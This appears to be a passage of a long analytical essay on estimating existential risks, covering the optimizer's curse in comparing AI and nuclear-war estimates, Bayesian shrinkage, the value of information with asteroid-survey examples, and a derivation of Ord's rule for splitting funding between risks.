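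Examining more threats turns up slightly more dangerous ones, but the estimates rise much faster than the true risks. Reducing the errors from three orders of magnitude to two hardly improves the choice of threat, but reducing them to one leads to choosing a threat whose true risk is about ten times higher, because the ranking starts to reflect how dangerous the threats are.

A general bias towards pessimism or optimism doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every estimate by the same amount. titotal reports a 100-billion-fold overestimate for an evaluator who exaggerates every threat by a factor of 1,000. That looks like a mistake, because 60,000 times 1,000 is only 60 million.

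The curse can also disappear. Combining a much flatter power law, ten threats, smaller errors and a strong optimistic bias produced an underestimate. Moving the exponent, the number of threats and the size of the errors to the opposite extremes produced an overestimate by a factor of a trillion, which is possible only if the true risk is below one in a trillion.

A mixed case matters most for comparing AI with nuclear war. Of the 100 threats, 50 are "grounded", with errors of one order of magnitude, and 50 are "speculative", with errors of two. The true risks come from the same power law in both groups. In the median run, the speculative threat with the highest estimate looks 175 times as dangerous as the grounded threat with the highest estimate, but the grounded threat is actually about 4 times as dangerous as the speculative one. This happens because the evaluator's estimates are accurate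 enough for grounded threats that the one she picks tends to be a serious risk, while her pick among the speculative threats is close to random.

Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, which is less than the factor of 175. titotal concludes that if Ord considered the AI estimate much less certain, he could consistently stand by both estimates and still think nuclear war is the greater danger. titotal doesn't claim that Ord should think this.

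### Objections to the simulation

The reader dan.pandori replied that the parameters fully explain the result, because they give the true risks too small a range and the errors too large a one. Under the power law, the logarithms of the true risks have a standard deviation of 0.43/(α − 1) orders of magnitude, where α is the exponent. With α = 2, that is 0.43, compared with 2 for the errors. The true risks differ so little compared with the errors that the model is almost Smith and Winkler's worst case, in which all options are equally good. For ten such options, their expected overestimate of 1.54 standard deviations is 3.1 orders of magnitude here, or a factor of about 1,200, which is close to the factor of about 1,000 in titotal's simulation with ten threats.

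titotal answered with a run that used an exponent of 1.5 and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The true risks in that run spanned seven orders of magnitude, and the median overestimate over many such runs was still more than a factor of 100. So the objection removes most of the effect but not all of it.

titotal based the size of the errors on how widely people's answers differ. In a survey that titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes, AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The 2022 tournament gives a less extreme picture. If its forecasts followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles would imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 orders of magnitude for AI and 1.1 for nuclear war. Those figures are close to titotal's settings for speculative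 and grounded threats. They measure disagreement, though, which leaves out any error that everybody shares and overstates the error in a pooled estimate.

The power law is harder to defend. titotal chose it because it roughly fits earthquakes, war deaths, asteroid impacts and many other measures of danger, but concedes that each of these compares large and small events of one kind, while the model compares different kinds of danger. In the simulation, a threat has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a true risk above 1%, so there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the 100 threats does. Another reader, Jack_S, objected that the model leaves out genuinely high risks by assumption. He is right, so the simulation can only show how a list of tiny risks could produce a 10% estimate for AI, and can't be evidence against a true risk of that size.

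Jack_S also objected that nobody in the model learns anything. Real researchers examine their top threats more closely than the rest, and evidence about AI systems' hacking abilities and deceptive behaviour has come in since the early estimates. titotal had argued in the original post that scrutiny corrects errors where experiments can settle a question, as with drug trials or asteroid orbits, but that no experiment tests the probability of extinction. The tournament's forecasters barely converged when they debated that probability.

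AI, nuclear war and pandemics keep coming out near the top of different groups' rankings, whereas the groups should pick different winners if their rankings were mostly noise. titotal thinks they agree because they copied an early error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, thought in 1999 that nanotechnology was the top threat and later decided it was AI. His circle overlapped with the effective altruism movement, and Ord had worked alongside Nick Bostrom, another early writer on the subject. Jack_S found this explanation far-fetched, because it would mean that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Chinese researchers with quite different backgrounds all adopted the same mistake regardless of the arguments. He thinks several people identified the danger independently, often before anyone had ranked it.

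How much independent discovery helps depends on how independent it was. If each of n people makes an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates on a logarithmic scale has an error of

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the estimates of four people with independent errors would reduce an error of two orders of magnitude to one. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even a thousand people's estimates would only reduce it to about 1.4. The tournament offers a rough check on titotal's story. Only 9% of the superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meeting, but the group still ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Their estimate of that risk was a twenty-sixth of Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from AI. AI's top ranking therefore seems to depend less on one community than the size of the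 estimate does.

Correlation between one evaluator's errors about different threats also weakens the optimizer's curse. In Smith and Winkler's example with two equal options, perfectly correlated errors leave the higher estimate equally likely to be too high or too low, because they shift both estimates by the same amount. titotal left out such correlation and expects that including it would reduce the effect. The correlation is probably substantial for existential risks, since people who give high estimates for one danger tend to give high estimates for the others. A pessimistic forecaster's estimates could still all be too high, but picking the largest would not be the cause.

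### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler propose treating an estimate as a noisy reading and combining it with what you would have expected beforehand, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the estimate towards the prior expectation, with noisier estimates pulled further.

For existential risk, it is easiest to do this in logarithms to base 10. Let t be the logarithm of the true risk and e the logarithm of the estimate. Suppose that, before seeing the estimate, a funder's beliefs about t follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ. Suppose also that e equals t plus an error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two curves:

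p(t | e) ∝ exp(−(t − m)²/2τ²) · exp(−(e − t)²/2σ²)

Collecting the terms in t gives another bell curve, with

mean = m + B(e − m)

variance = B·σ²

where B = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The shrinkage factor B is the weight on the estimate, and the prior gets the rest. If the errors are as large as the real differences between risks, the estimate and the prior get equal weight. The formula does not depend on the number of risks. Someone who has the right prior and shrinks every estimate before ranking them needs no further correction for having picked the largest.

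For illustration, suppose the estimate is 10% (e = −1), the prior median is 1 in 100,000 (m = −5), and τ is 1.5. This τ means the funder thought it about 68% likely that the risk was within a factor of 32 of the prior median. If σ is 1, B is 2.25/3.25, or 0.69, and the corrected logarithm is −5 + 0.69 × 4 = −2.23, which gives a median of about 0.6%. If σ is 2, B falls to 0.36 and the median to about 0.03%.

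The table gives these results and three others with the same prior. In calculating the means, it counts any value above 100% as 100%.

| Estimate | Error (σ) | Weight on the estimate (B) | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.69 | 0.59% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 2 | 0.36 | 0.028% | 0.88% |
| 3% | 2 | 0.36 | 0.018% | 0.61% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.69 | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.69 | 0.024% | 0.15% |

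### Why the mean falls less than the median

With errors of two orders of magnitude, the corrected median is about 1/360 of the 10% estimate, but the corrected mean is about 1/11 of it. Doubt about an estimate makes it likely that the true risk is much lower, but the estimate could still be right or even too low. In this example, the funder gives a 1.6% credence to the risk being 10% or more, and that possibility contributes about three fifths of her mean.

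The mean is the right figure for valuing a programme that removes a fixed proportion of the risk. Such a programme, worth $100 million at a risk of 10%, is worth about $9 million at the corrected mean and less than $300,000 at the corrected median.

titotal's headline factor is a median too. In that model, a threat with an estimate of 10% has a median true risk of about 1 in 2.3 million, but its mean true risk is about 1 in 29,000. The estimate is too high by a factor of more than 200,000 on one measure and about 3,000 on the other. A factor of 3,000 would still change any budget, but it comes from a prior that almost excludes large risks.

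### When the correction changes the ranking

If every estimate has the same error and the same prior, B is the same for all of them, so the correction pulls the estimates closer together without changing their order.

Unequal errors can reverse the ranking. In the table, the speculative 3% estimate ends up with a lower mean than the better-grounded 1% estimate (0.61% against 0.73%) and a much lower median. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* reports the same effect in a simulation of charities, where the speculative half had errors four times as large as the other half's. The charity with the highest raw estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually wrong. After shrinkage, the top charity was well-evidenced about 90% of the time, and choosing it was right about 75% of the time.

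The comparison between Ord's figures for AI and nuclear war is less clear-cut, and which risk ranks higher depends on the prior. Suppose the 10% for AI has an error of two orders of magnitude and the 0.1% for nuclear war has an error of one. With the prior from the worked example, the hundredfold gap almost disappears in the medians, which are 0.028% for AI and 0.024% for nuclear war, but the mean for AI is still about six times as high. Changing only the prior, to titotal's power law, reverses the order even in the means, with nuclear war at about 1 in 14,000 and AI at about 1 in 29,000.

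### Where a prior could come from

After presenting the Bayesian remedy in lecture notes, Ben-Haim asks, "where do you get these pdf's?" (A pdf is a probability density function, such as the bell curve for the prior.) Analysts who run many similar experiments can learn the prior from the results. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a model that does this, which combines information across experiments while shrinking each result by its own amount. But nobody has a set of existential risks whose true sizes are known.

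The nearest substitute is a list of estimates such as Ord's. On a logarithmic scale, his eleven entries average about 1 in 2,600, with a standard deviation of 2.35 orders of magnitude. That spread combines real differences between risks with errors in the estimates, and the list doesn't show how much comes from each. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, the real differences have a standard deviation of about 1.2, and the correction lowers the 10% estimate for AI to a mean of 2.4%. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the real differences have a standard deviation of about 2.1, and the corrected mean is about 16%, higher than the original estimate. More than a third of that 16% comes from the part of the bell curve above 100%, so the curve is a poor fit for risks this large. The list also omits dangers that Ord considered too small to mention.

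A prior could instead come from a judgement about how plausible the claim was before anyone argued for it. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the philosopher David Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, argues that a serious near-term existential risk from AI is not very plausible at the outset, and that nobody has offered enough evidence to overcome a low prior. But people disagree about which starting point is modest. Daniel Friedrich, one of titotal's readers, was unsure which way a prior should push him. A low estimate of the risk might require confidence that AI progress will stall, and he thought that claim at least as bold as the claim that the risk is serious.

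Another reader, Jim Buhler, asked whether different causes share a prior. Someone who has seen hundreds of health programmes has good reason to doubt that a new one is a hundred times better than the rest, but much less reason to expect the risk from AI to resemble the risk from asteroids. Humanity's survival record supports a low prior for natural risks but not for new technologies. A separate prior for new technologies, with a higher median or a wider spread, would shrink the AI estimate less than a shared prior would, but it would rest on the same judgements about them that produced the estimate.

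That overlap creates a risk of correcting twice. The charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence comes mostly from a single trial, and titotal warns against adding a full correction for the curse on top. Ord's 10% may likewise already include some scepticism. titotal accepts that a forecaster might quietly lower a first guess of 20% to 5% out of modesty, but doubts that anyone does so by the right amount. A funder who wants to correct the 10% therefore needs to know what Ord would have estimated without any such caution, and she can't work that out from the published figure.

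## When it pays to study how large a risk is

A funder who has averaged, pooled and shrunk the published estimates may still think the risk from AI could be anything from negligible to enormous. She can divide her budget now, or first spend part of it on finding out how large the risk is. In decision theory, the value of that research is how much better she would do on average if she learned something first than if she chose now.

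### What knowledge is worth

Write a for an action the funder could take, θ for everything she is unsure of, and U(a, θ) for the good the action does if θ is the truth. If she chooses now, the best she can do is pick the action with the highest average. If somebody told her θ first, she could pick the best action for that particular θ. The average difference is the expected value of perfect information:

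EVPI = E[max_a U(a, θ)] − max_a E[U(a, θ)]

Nobody ever learns everything. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, also define the value of learning one quantity φ exactly while remaining unsure of the rest. This is the expected value of partial perfect information:

EVPPI(φ) = E_φ[max_a E[U(a, θ) | φ]] − max_a E[U(a, θ)]

A real study produces data y, which provide only partial information about φ. Replacing φ with y in the same formula gives the value of those data, called the expected value of sample information (EVSI). The study is worth doing if its EVSI is higher than its cost.

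Partial information about φ can't be worth more than knowing φ exactly, and knowing φ can't be worth more than knowing everything relevant to the decision, so EVPI is an upper limit on the value of any study. A funder can reject a study that costs more than the EVPI without working out how accurate it would be. For a single decision-maker, EVPI also can't be negative, which *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) calls a well-known result. She can always ignore what she has learned and do what she would have done anyway.

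If one action is best for every possible θ, the two terms in the EVPI formula are equal and EVPI is zero. A finding therefore has value only if some possible result, even an unlikely one, would change what the funder does. In most cases, this condition decides whether the size of a risk is worth studying.

### AI against pandemics

Suppose a given amount of effort removes 1% of whichever risk the funder spends it on, and she knows that the pandemic risk is 1%. She thinks the AI risk is 20% with probability 0.3, and otherwise 0.1%. Her average for AI is

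0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 6.07%

AI is therefore the better choice. If she learned the truth first, she would still choose AI when its risk was 20%, but she would switch to pandemics when it was 0.1%. The risk she worked on would then average

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%

This is only about 10% better. Perfect knowledge would change her choice 70% of the time, but only when neither choice removes much risk.

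Now suppose she gives the 20% figure a probability of only 0.04. Her average for AI falls to 0.896%, slightly below the 1% pandemic risk, so she would choose pandemics. With perfect knowledge, the risk she worked on would average 1.76%, which is 76% larger than without it. She would change her choice only 4% of the time, but she would then be working on a risk of 20% instead of 1%.

| | 20% AI risk has probability 0.3 | 20% AI risk has probability 0.04 |
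|---|---|---|
| Average AI risk | 6.07% | 0.896% |
| Better choice now | AI | Pandemics |
| Risk removed by choosing now (percentage points) | 0.0607 | 0.0100 |
| Risk removed with perfect knowledge (percentage points) | 0.0670 | 0.0176 |
| Improvement | 10% | 76% |
| Largest share of the budget worth paying for perfect knowledge | 9% | 43% |

Perfect knowledge is most useful when the options are nearly tied. At a probability of about 0.045, AI and pandemics are exactly tied, and the improvement peaks at 86%.

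The improvement looks less dramatic in absolute terms. Perfect knowledge removes an extra 0.0063 percentage points of risk when the probability is 0.3 and an extra 0.0076 when it is 0.04, only about a fifth more. But the percentage improvement matters more, because the study and the work are funded from the same budget. The last row of the table follows from that percentage. If the funder spends a share f of her budget on perfect knowledge, she has 1 − f left for the work, so the purchase is worthwhile only if (1 − f) × 6.7 is more than 6.07 when the probability is 0.3, or (1 − f) × 1.76 is more than 1 when it is 0.04.

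The two cases differ even more when the study is imperfect. Suppose a study reports whether the AI risk is high or low, and is right 80% of the time either way. If the funder starts with a 0.04 probability that the risk is high, a report of "high" raises her average for AI to 2.9%, so she switches to AI. Having the study improves her result by 44% on average. If she starts at 0.3, a report of "low" reduces her average for AI only to 2.0%, which is still twice the pandemic risk. She would therefore ignore the study, and it has no value to her. To have any value, it would have to be right more than 90% of the time, but for the funder who starts at 0.04, anything above about 53% is enough.

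### Sensitivity and research value

These cases show that Ord's inference is incomplete, because greater uncertainty about the total risk doesn't always make research more useful. In both, the AI risk is the only thing the funder is unsure of, so it accounts for all of her uncertainty about the total. When the 20% figure has a probability of 0.3, the variance of the total is more than five times as high as in the other case, but research helps less. A range of 3% to 30% for AI would not be worth narrowing at all, because the funder would choose AI over pandemics at every value in that range.

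Sensitivity and research value are the same for one decision, in which the funder must state the total risk and her penalty is the square of her error. Jackson and colleagues show that the value of learning φ is then the average fall in the variance of the total, which the first-order sensitivity index expresses as a proportion of that variance. This penalty suits their application, estimating how common HIV was among men who have sex with men in London, because the estimate itself was the goal. A funder who has to choose between programmes has a different goal from estimating the total risk.

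Ord's figures show that a risk can account for most of the uncertainty in the total, yet learning its exact size may improve a funder's decision only slightly. He puts the risk from AI at 10% and from engineered pandemics at 3.3%. Suppose each risk is equally likely to be a third of his estimate, equal to it, or three times as high, and that equal effort removes an equal proportion of either risk. AI accounted for 82% of the variance in the total when every entry was uncertain in this way, but learning the exact AI risk would improve the funder's result by only 3.4%. She would switch from AI to pandemics only if the AI risk turned out to be 3.3%, and even then she would gain little, because the average for pandemics is 4.8%. Learning only the pandemic risk wouldn't improve her result, because even its highest value, 10%, is below the 14.4% average for AI. Learning both would improve her result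 by 5.1%, so the pandemic risk is useful to learn if she also learns the AI risk.

Some quantities that don't affect the total risk can matter more. Suppose the funder knows that Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics are exactly right, and that her effort would remove 1% of the pandemic risk if she spent it there. She thinks the same effort spent on AI is equally likely to remove 2% or 0.02% of the AI risk. AI is the better choice on average, but learning which figure is right before she chooses would improve her result by about 16% on average. The total risk before she acts is the same either way, so a sensitivity analysis of that total would not show that this question matters.

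A large gap between risks can be a reason not to study their size further. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which the largest extinction risk is 1 in 100,000 per year and the next is 1 in 10 billion. Cutting the largest by 10% then does more good than halving all the others. This would hold even if the largest estimate were off by a factor of a thousand, so refining it would hardly help.

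Sensitivity is still useful for ruling out research. If a risk is tiny and well understood, such as the risk from stellar explosions, no plausible finding would make it this funder's best choice. A finding about one of the smaller risks can move her money towards it only if the range of estimates for that risk is wide and includes high values. It is also a simplification to assume that she funds only one risk. If she splits her budget, almost any new estimate will move some money, though small moves usually do little good.

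### Barrett's calculation

Barrett applied the value of information to actual catastrophic risks. He did not want to put a price on preventing a global catastrophe, since published values range from $10 billion to infinity. He compared measures by their cost-effectiveness instead:

CE_i = (p₀ − p_i) / c_i

Here p₀ is the yearly probability of a global catastrophe if nobody does anything new, p_i is the probability with measure i in place, and c_i is what the measure costs. Let b be the measure that looks best before the research and a the one that looks best after it, and let r_b and r_a be the amounts of risk that each removes, as judged at the time. In this notation, his value of perfect information is

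CEEVPI = E[c_b × r_a / r_b − c_a]

Suppose the best measure before the research costs $10 million and removes one unit of risk. After the research, a measure that costs $12 million turns out to remove two units. At the old price, two units would have cost $20 million, so the research was worth up to $8 million.

His example has three risks. These are his inputs, with the average of each range added.

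| Risk | Assumed yearly probability of a global catastrophe | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Visible asteroids over 1 km | 1 in 300,000, times the 15% not yet found, give or take a factor of two | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Dark comets | Between zero and four times 1 in 300,000, give or take a factor of two | 1 in 130,000 |
| Nuclear war | Between zero and 1 in 1,000, most likely 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,700 |

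The $7.5 billion for tracking and deflection covers 30 years at $250 million a year. The programme removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from visible asteroids, but does nothing about dark comets, which telescopes may not see until they are heading for Earth. The $1.8 trillion food stockpile is costed at 70 cents a day for each of seven billion people, and it removes between 10% and 90% of each of the three risks.

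Including nuclear war reverses the ranking of the two measures and makes the choice less certain. Without nuclear war, tracking is the more cost-effective measure in 99.9% of the simulation's rounds. With it, the stockpile is better in 80% of rounds and tracking in 20%. Barrett's value of perfect information rises from $400 million to $2 billion.

Knowledge should be worth more when nuclear war is included, because it is then more likely to change the choice. The dollar figures are harder to accept. If tracking is best in 99.9% of rounds, perfect knowledge would change the choice in only one round in a thousand. With Barrett's inputs, those switches would raise the average cost-effectiveness by less than 0.05%, which is worth under $4 million on a $7.5 billion programme.

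The rest of the $400 million may reflect Barrett's claim that research can be worth paying for even if the best option is expected to be the same afterwards. This conflicts with the condition that research must be able to change a decision. The claim is right if "expected" means "likely", since a small chance of switching has some value, but wrong if the option can never change. The funder may learn that her measure removes more or less risk than she thought, but these surprises average out to zero, and she buys the same thing either way. Learning the size of the benefit could still help her decide how much of the measure to buy, but then the research would be changing her decision.

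The model leaves out AI, pandemics and every other risk, although a food stockpile might also help in a pandemic. It treats every global catastrophe as equally bad and ignores budget limits, timing and the actual cost of research. It also assumes one well-funded actor whose main aim is to reduce catastrophic risk cost-effectively, whereas in reality many agencies, companies and charities with other goals make the decisions. Barrett acknowledges most of these gaps. He proposes starting with a rough model of all the risks and measures, then using the value of information to decide which parts to study in more detail. This avoids having to analyse everything in detail at once, though the rough model still needs a range for every input.

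### The asteroid survey

The 15% in Barrett's asteroid estimate comes from the most successful attempt so far to lower the estimate of a catastrophic risk by studying it. In 1991, a working group sponsored by NASA proposed the Spaceguard Survey, a census of near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across, which could disrupt the climate and kill billions of people if one hit. In 1998, NASA committed to finding 90% of them within ten years. Morrison (2008), *NEO News (07/01/08) Population and impact frequency*, reprints the astronomer Alan Harris's assessment of the results, written for *Nature*. By June 2008, astronomers had found 742 such asteroids, about 79% of the 940 that Harris thought existed, and none posed more than a negligible danger for the next 50 to 100 years.

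The estimated risk fell for two reasons. First, astronomers lowered their estimate of the number of asteroids more than a kilometre across, from about 2,000 in 1990 to closer to 1,000 by 2004. This alone cut a person's estimated lifetime risk of dying in an impact from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000. Second, they checked the orbits of the asteroids they found. The remaining risk is the chance that any one undiscovered asteroid will hit, multiplied by the number still undiscovered, so each asteroid they rule out reduces it. Harris calculated that the risk from the largest impacts had fallen by more than a factor of ten.

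*NEO News (01/15/04) Risk Reduction* (Morrison, 2004) collected arguments from astronomers who denied that the survey had reduced any risk. David Tholen said that if no large asteroid is on course to hit the Earth, the risk has been zero all along, and only moving an asteroid could change the risk. The journalist Oliver Morton thought the survey had made people safer, but that its purpose was to tell them accurately how safe they were.

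The value of information explains why the survey was worth paying for even if Tholen is right, since either result could change what people do. If astronomers had found an asteroid on a collision course, governments would have had decades to deflect it or store food. Since they found none, funders could move on to other dangers. GiveWell, which uses short reviews to decide which causes to look into further, cites an estimate that the remaining asteroid risk is equivalent to fewer than 100 deaths a year. The search was also cheap. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on it, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010).

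Continuing the survey to smaller asteroids is a separate decision, because they are harder to find and threaten regions rather than civilisation. In 2003 a NASA team recommended finding 90% of those above 140 metres, to deal with a remaining risk equivalent to about 300 deaths a year. Harris's later count of smaller asteroids lowered that estimate to about 80. He doubted that reducing the risk further justified another survey, though he expected the scientific rewards to remain high. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about these smaller objects. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) puts the proportion found at over 95% above a kilometre but only about 40% between 140 metres and a kilometre. *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) cites 88% for asteroids above a kilometre.

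Observation can completely settle how large a risk is, as it did recently for the asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024 and soon put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 as high as 3.1%. According to *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* (Strickland, 2026), more observations ruled that out but left a 4.3% chance that it would hit the Moon, until the James Webb Space Telescope found it again in February 2026 and ruled that out too. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) notes that those measurements exclude an impact on either body for at least a century.

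Few other risks can be studied this way. Asteroids are separate objects that astronomers can count, and their orbits are predictable for about a human lifetime. Supernovae are similar because a star shows signs of nearing the end of its life. According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, astronomers are highly unlikely to find one close enough to threaten the Earth in the next several million years. Dark comets are less suited to this approach because they are hard to see in time. Volcanologists have no comparable way to show that a given supervolcano is safe.

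Tholen's point that the risk "has been zero all along" does not apply to nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI, because the danger from them depends largely on what people will decide. No observation made today could show whether two governments will mishandle a crisis in 2050. Research can still make progress on the parts of these risks that depend on existing facts, such as whether a pathogen that could kill everyone is biologically possible.

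### What can make a study worthless

The uncertainty may be irreducible. In the worked cases, "perfect knowledge" meant knowing whether the AI risk was 20% or 0.1%, not whether a catastrophe would happen, but even that may be unattainable. If the difference between 20% and 0.1% depends on laws that nobody has drafted and systems that nobody has designed, no study can reach 90% accuracy now, and the funder who starts at 0.3 will never find one worth buying. EVPI is still a valid upper limit on a study's value, but the achievable value could be zero.

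The results may also arrive too late. Suppose effort on either risk is useful only until 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI, and a perfect study would take five of the remaining 12 years. If the funder works on her current best choice while she waits, the 10% improvement shrinks to 6% and the 76% improvement to 44%. Suppose instead that her staff do nothing until the results are in, and she can't save their time for later. She then does 36% worse than she would have without the study if she starts at 0.3, and only 3% better if she starts at 0.04. Uncertainty about the largest risk is therefore rarely a good reason to delay all work on it, even when the uncertainty is worth resolving.

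A finding also has to persuade whoever controls the money. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Its survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Someone certain that the risk is zero will see no value in studying it, so the people whose minds most need changing may be the least interested in funding the research. The 2022 tournament paid participants to persuade each other, and few changed their minds. If a study would change how only a tenth of the money is spent, its value is roughly a tenth of what the formula gives.

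One way to avoid this is to agree in advance on what would count as evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that researchers who can't estimate the probability precisely can still ask which assumptions matter, what evidence would change the assessment, and which interventions work across plausible conditions. A study of these questions could influence a decision without producing a new probability estimate.

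Finally, some knowledge is dangerous. Information can't have negative value for a single decision-maker who is free to ignore it, but it can when other people can use it too. Experiments that make bird flu viruses spread between mammals may help scientists recognise a natural strain that is close to becoming a pandemic, but they could also teach a terrorist how to make one. Suppose such an experiment cuts a 3% risk by 1% of its size by improving the defenders' response, but raises it by 5% of its size by helping attackers. The first effect lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points and the second raises it by 0.15, so the experiment does net harm even if it costs nothing. Asteroid surveys have little of this problem, because knowing where an asteroid is does not make it more likely to hit.

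### When the absolute size of the risk matters

A funder choosing between AI and pandemics only needs to know which offers the better return. But a government deciding how much to spend on existential risk in total, or whether to slow down a technology, has to compare a risk with things that aren't existential risks. The size of the risk then matters directly, so Ord's case for better estimates is much stronger.

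Suppose a measure costs C and removes a proportion r of a risk p, and avoiding the catastrophe is worth V. The measure is worth its cost if r × p × V is more than C, which means that p has to be above a threshold:

p\* = C / (r × V)

A better estimate has value if it could move p across the threshold. For illustration, count only the eight billion people alive now and value each life at $1 million, so V is $8,000 trillion. A $10 billion safety programme that removes 1% of the AI risk is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 in 8,000. The superforecasters' 0.38% and Ord's 10% are both far above that, so the government should fund the programme whichever estimate is right.

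Now suppose that slowing down AI would cost $10 trillion in lost output and remove 10% of the risk. The threshold rises to 1.25%, which lies between the two estimates. If the government thinks them equally likely, it should slow AI down, because their average, 5.2%, is above the threshold. But knowing the true risk would be worth about $3.5 trillion, because the government could avoid slowing AI down if the risk is only 0.38%. No plausible budget for research on the size of the risk comes close to that. The calculation leaves out the help that AI might give against other dangers, and including it would raise the threshold.

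These results depend on V, which is an ethical judgement as well as an economic one. If the government also counts future generations and V is a thousand times as high, the threshold for slowing AI down falls from 1.25% to about 1 in 80,000. The slowdown is then worthwhile under both estimates, so learning which is right wouldn't change the decision. In some economic models, high spending is justified even without such a large multiplier. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would in some scenarios give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even small extinction risks from AI. The world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, so if that model is even roughly right, governments don't need a more precise estimate to know that they should spend more. They would need one to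 decide on a slowdown whose cost is close to what they think the reduction in risk is worth.

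## Dividing effort between risks

So far the funder has put her whole budget into whichever risk came out best. That makes sense only if her last dollar does about as much good as her first. Usually it does less, because the first people to work on a problem take the most promising projects. When returns diminish in this way, she should normally split the money. Ord proposes in *The Precipice* (p. 182) that if several risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should give each one resources in proportion to its contribution to the total risk. Tractability here means the proportion of a risk that a given increase in effort removes.

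### Deriving the rule

Write p_i for the size of risk i, x_i for the effort spent on it and k_i for its tractability. Suppose returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of effort brings the same additional benefit. Apart from a constant, the amount of risk removed is then

R = Σ k_i p_i ln(x_i)

One more dollar on risk i removes k_i p_i / x_i. If this is higher for AI than for pandemics, moving a dollar from pandemics to AI removes more risk altogether, so the best split makes it equal for every risk. That requires x_i to be proportional to k_i p_i. With a total budget of B,

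x_i = B · k_i p_i / Σ k_j p_j

If all the risks are equally tractable, the k's cancel and what remains is Ord's rule.

On his estimates, the rule would give AI about $53 million of every $100 million. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen anthropogenic risks would get $18 million each, nuclear war about $500,000, and asteroids and comets $530. That last amount is too little to run an asteroid survey, so funders can't apply the rule literally to the smallest risks.

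If the size of a risk is unknown, the funder can use its mean in the formula, because R is proportional to each p_i. If tractability is also unknown, the funder needs the mean of the product k_i p_i.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

The derivation depends on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for this assumption in a series of essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starting with problems so unfamiliar that nobody knows their difficulty to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a precise description of human values.

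He assumes that a problem has some difficulty D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves it completely. Someone very unsure of D might spread her credence evenly on a logarithmic scale between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. The chance that spending z solves the problem is then

ln(z/a) / ln(b/a)

and the chance that one more dollar solves it is 1 / (z · ln(b/a)).

Suppose solving a problem could cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion, and each doubling of the budget within that range adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. An extra $1 million then adds about 1.1 percentage points after the first $10 million, but only 0.011 after the first billion. If the first billion has been spent without solving the problem, the lower costs are ruled out, which raises the chance that the next million will succeed to 0.043%. That chance is still small because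 the solution may cost billions more.

Nobody's credence is spread exactly like this. Cotton-Barratt claims that when people are this ignorant, their real curve is smooth and wide enough for a flat one to approximate it fairly well over the middle of the range. The approximation works less well if they know something about either end. A project might need a predictable block of work before the uncertain part begins, so that the first money spent has no chance of success. Some problems can't be solved at any price, and others might have a slow, expensive method that would certainly work, in which case the chance of success jumps when the budget is large enough to pay for it.

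The argument also doesn't cover work that repeats a known task. With Barrett's food stockpile, half the money feeds about half as many people, so returns are close to constant until there is enough food for everyone. Assuming logarithmic returns would badly undervalue the second half of the stockpile.

### A field of many problems

Reducing a risk usually involves solving many problems, and Cotton-Barratt gives a separate argument for that case. He assumes that the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more or less valuable to solve, and that no single solution is worth far more than the next best.

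Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million. Solving the first group costs $10 million, the second $100 million and the third $1 billion, but each group yields about the same benefit. Every tenfold increase in spending therefore buys roughly the same amount of progress, as it would with logarithmic returns.

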